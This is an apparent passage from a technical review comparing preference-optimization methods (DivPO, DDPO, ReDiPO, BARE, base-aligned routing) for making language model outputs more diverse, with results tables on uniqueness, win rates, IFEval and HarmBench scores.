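DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization*, prefers unusual good answers to typical poor ones. It samples all its candidates from the model being trained. A setting called ρ fixes the quality thresholds. With ρ = 0.1, an answer can be chosen if its reward score is in the top tenth of the range, and rejected if it is in the bottom tenth. DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by another model's judgment.

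DivPO worked very well on a narrow task. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. On average, 24% of the attributes in its valid outputs were unique. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 20% with fixed training pairs, and to 9% when the model kept generating new pairs as it learned. DivPO raised it to 45% with fixed pairs and as high as 54% with new ones, while the reward scores stayed about the same. An instruct model can therefore learn to give much more varied answers by training on its own rarer ones.

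The results on general instructions were more modest. This table counts unique words across 32 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, and gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unique words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% |
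| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% |

At most settings, DivPO avoided much of the loss of diversity that DPO causes but left the model less varied than it started. Only ρ = 0.4 improved both measures without losing DPO's gain in quality. At 0.5, the answers became almost twice as long, which inflates the word count, and the win rate fell by 11 points.

This helps to explain why DivPO did so poorly in Samuel and colleagues' comparison, where it changed the number of distinct answers by 0%, −6% and −4% on the three models. They used mixed open-ended prompts and their own implementation, which identified unusual answers by token probability. An answer can be improbable because of its wording, even when its idea is common. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) makes a similar criticism of measuring diversity by word counts or generation probability. Its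 method, DQO, instead rewards sets of answers whose embeddings span a large volume.

Selecting among a model's own answers also can't bring back ideas that the model never produces. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, SFT on Olmo 3's Instruct route cut the number of distinct stories out of 16 from 6.9 to 3.2, and DPO lowered it only to 2.8. Most of the variety was gone before DPO, so better preference pairs could have saved only a small part of it unless they included answers from other sources.

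The preferred answers could come from people. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure called deviation to the DPO objective. Deviation measures how much an answer differs from all the other answers to the same prompt, and the resulting method, DDPO, gives more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is unusual. According to The Decoder's *midjourney develops new method to improve llms creative writing range*, the trained models' texts were 23% more diverse, while their quality scores fell by 5%. For a prompt that began with someone asking a newly crowned king why he was shaking, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while a Llama 8B model trained with the new method wrote about bear princes and supernatural events underwater.

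Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO and ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B with 5,500 of DDPO's creative-writing prompts. DDPO trained on the human-written answers, while ReDiPO generated its own.

| Qwen3-4B | Instruct | Base | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers in 10 | 2.56 | 8.78 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| MTBench | 7.45 | 5.48 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| IFEval | 81.7% | 34.9% | 56.6% | 81.7% |
| HarmBench | 4.2% | 41.3% | 29.6% | 7.5% |
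| Arena-Hard | 28.8% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

DDPO produced more variety, but it also moved the model most of the way back to the base model's scores on safety and conversation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDPO, which is meant for creative writing and not for general assistants. Still, raw base answers may carry the same risk, because an instruct model would rarely write either them or these human stories. ReDiPO's HarmBench result also got worse here, rising from 4.2% to 7.5%. The intervals overlap, but the small safety improvement in the main experiment may depend on the prompts.

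### Combining the two models without DPO

*BARE* (2025) uses the same division of labor as ReDiPO, but to write training data. A base model drafts the examples and an instruct model refines them. In one test, the researchers generated school mathematics problems, fine-tuned a model on them and measured its accuracy on GSM8K:

| Problems drafted by | Refined by | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
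| Llama-3.1-70B base | – | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The last two rows compare GPT-4o with and without a base model's drafts, which is close to the comparison missing from ReDiPO. Scores were 13.4 points higher with the drafts, though some of that gain may come from a second pass over each problem, which GPT-4o's own problems didn't get. The test also measures how useful the problems are for training, not how varied the trained model's answers become. Even so, it is better evidence than ReDiPO provides that a base model can contribute something a strong instruct model doesn't produce by itself.

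Base-aligned collaboration, a 2025 method that Samuel and colleagues cite, uses a router to select either the base model or the post-trained model to generate each token. This leaves both models' weights unchanged, but both have to be available for every reply, whereas ReDiPO's extra computation happens once, during training.

Routing could in principle separate ideas from style, which a preference label can't. If a router let the base model pick the bakery's name and gave the rest to the instruct model, the answer would include "Gull & Grain" but not the aunt. If it let the base model write the opening, the aunt would probably appear as well.
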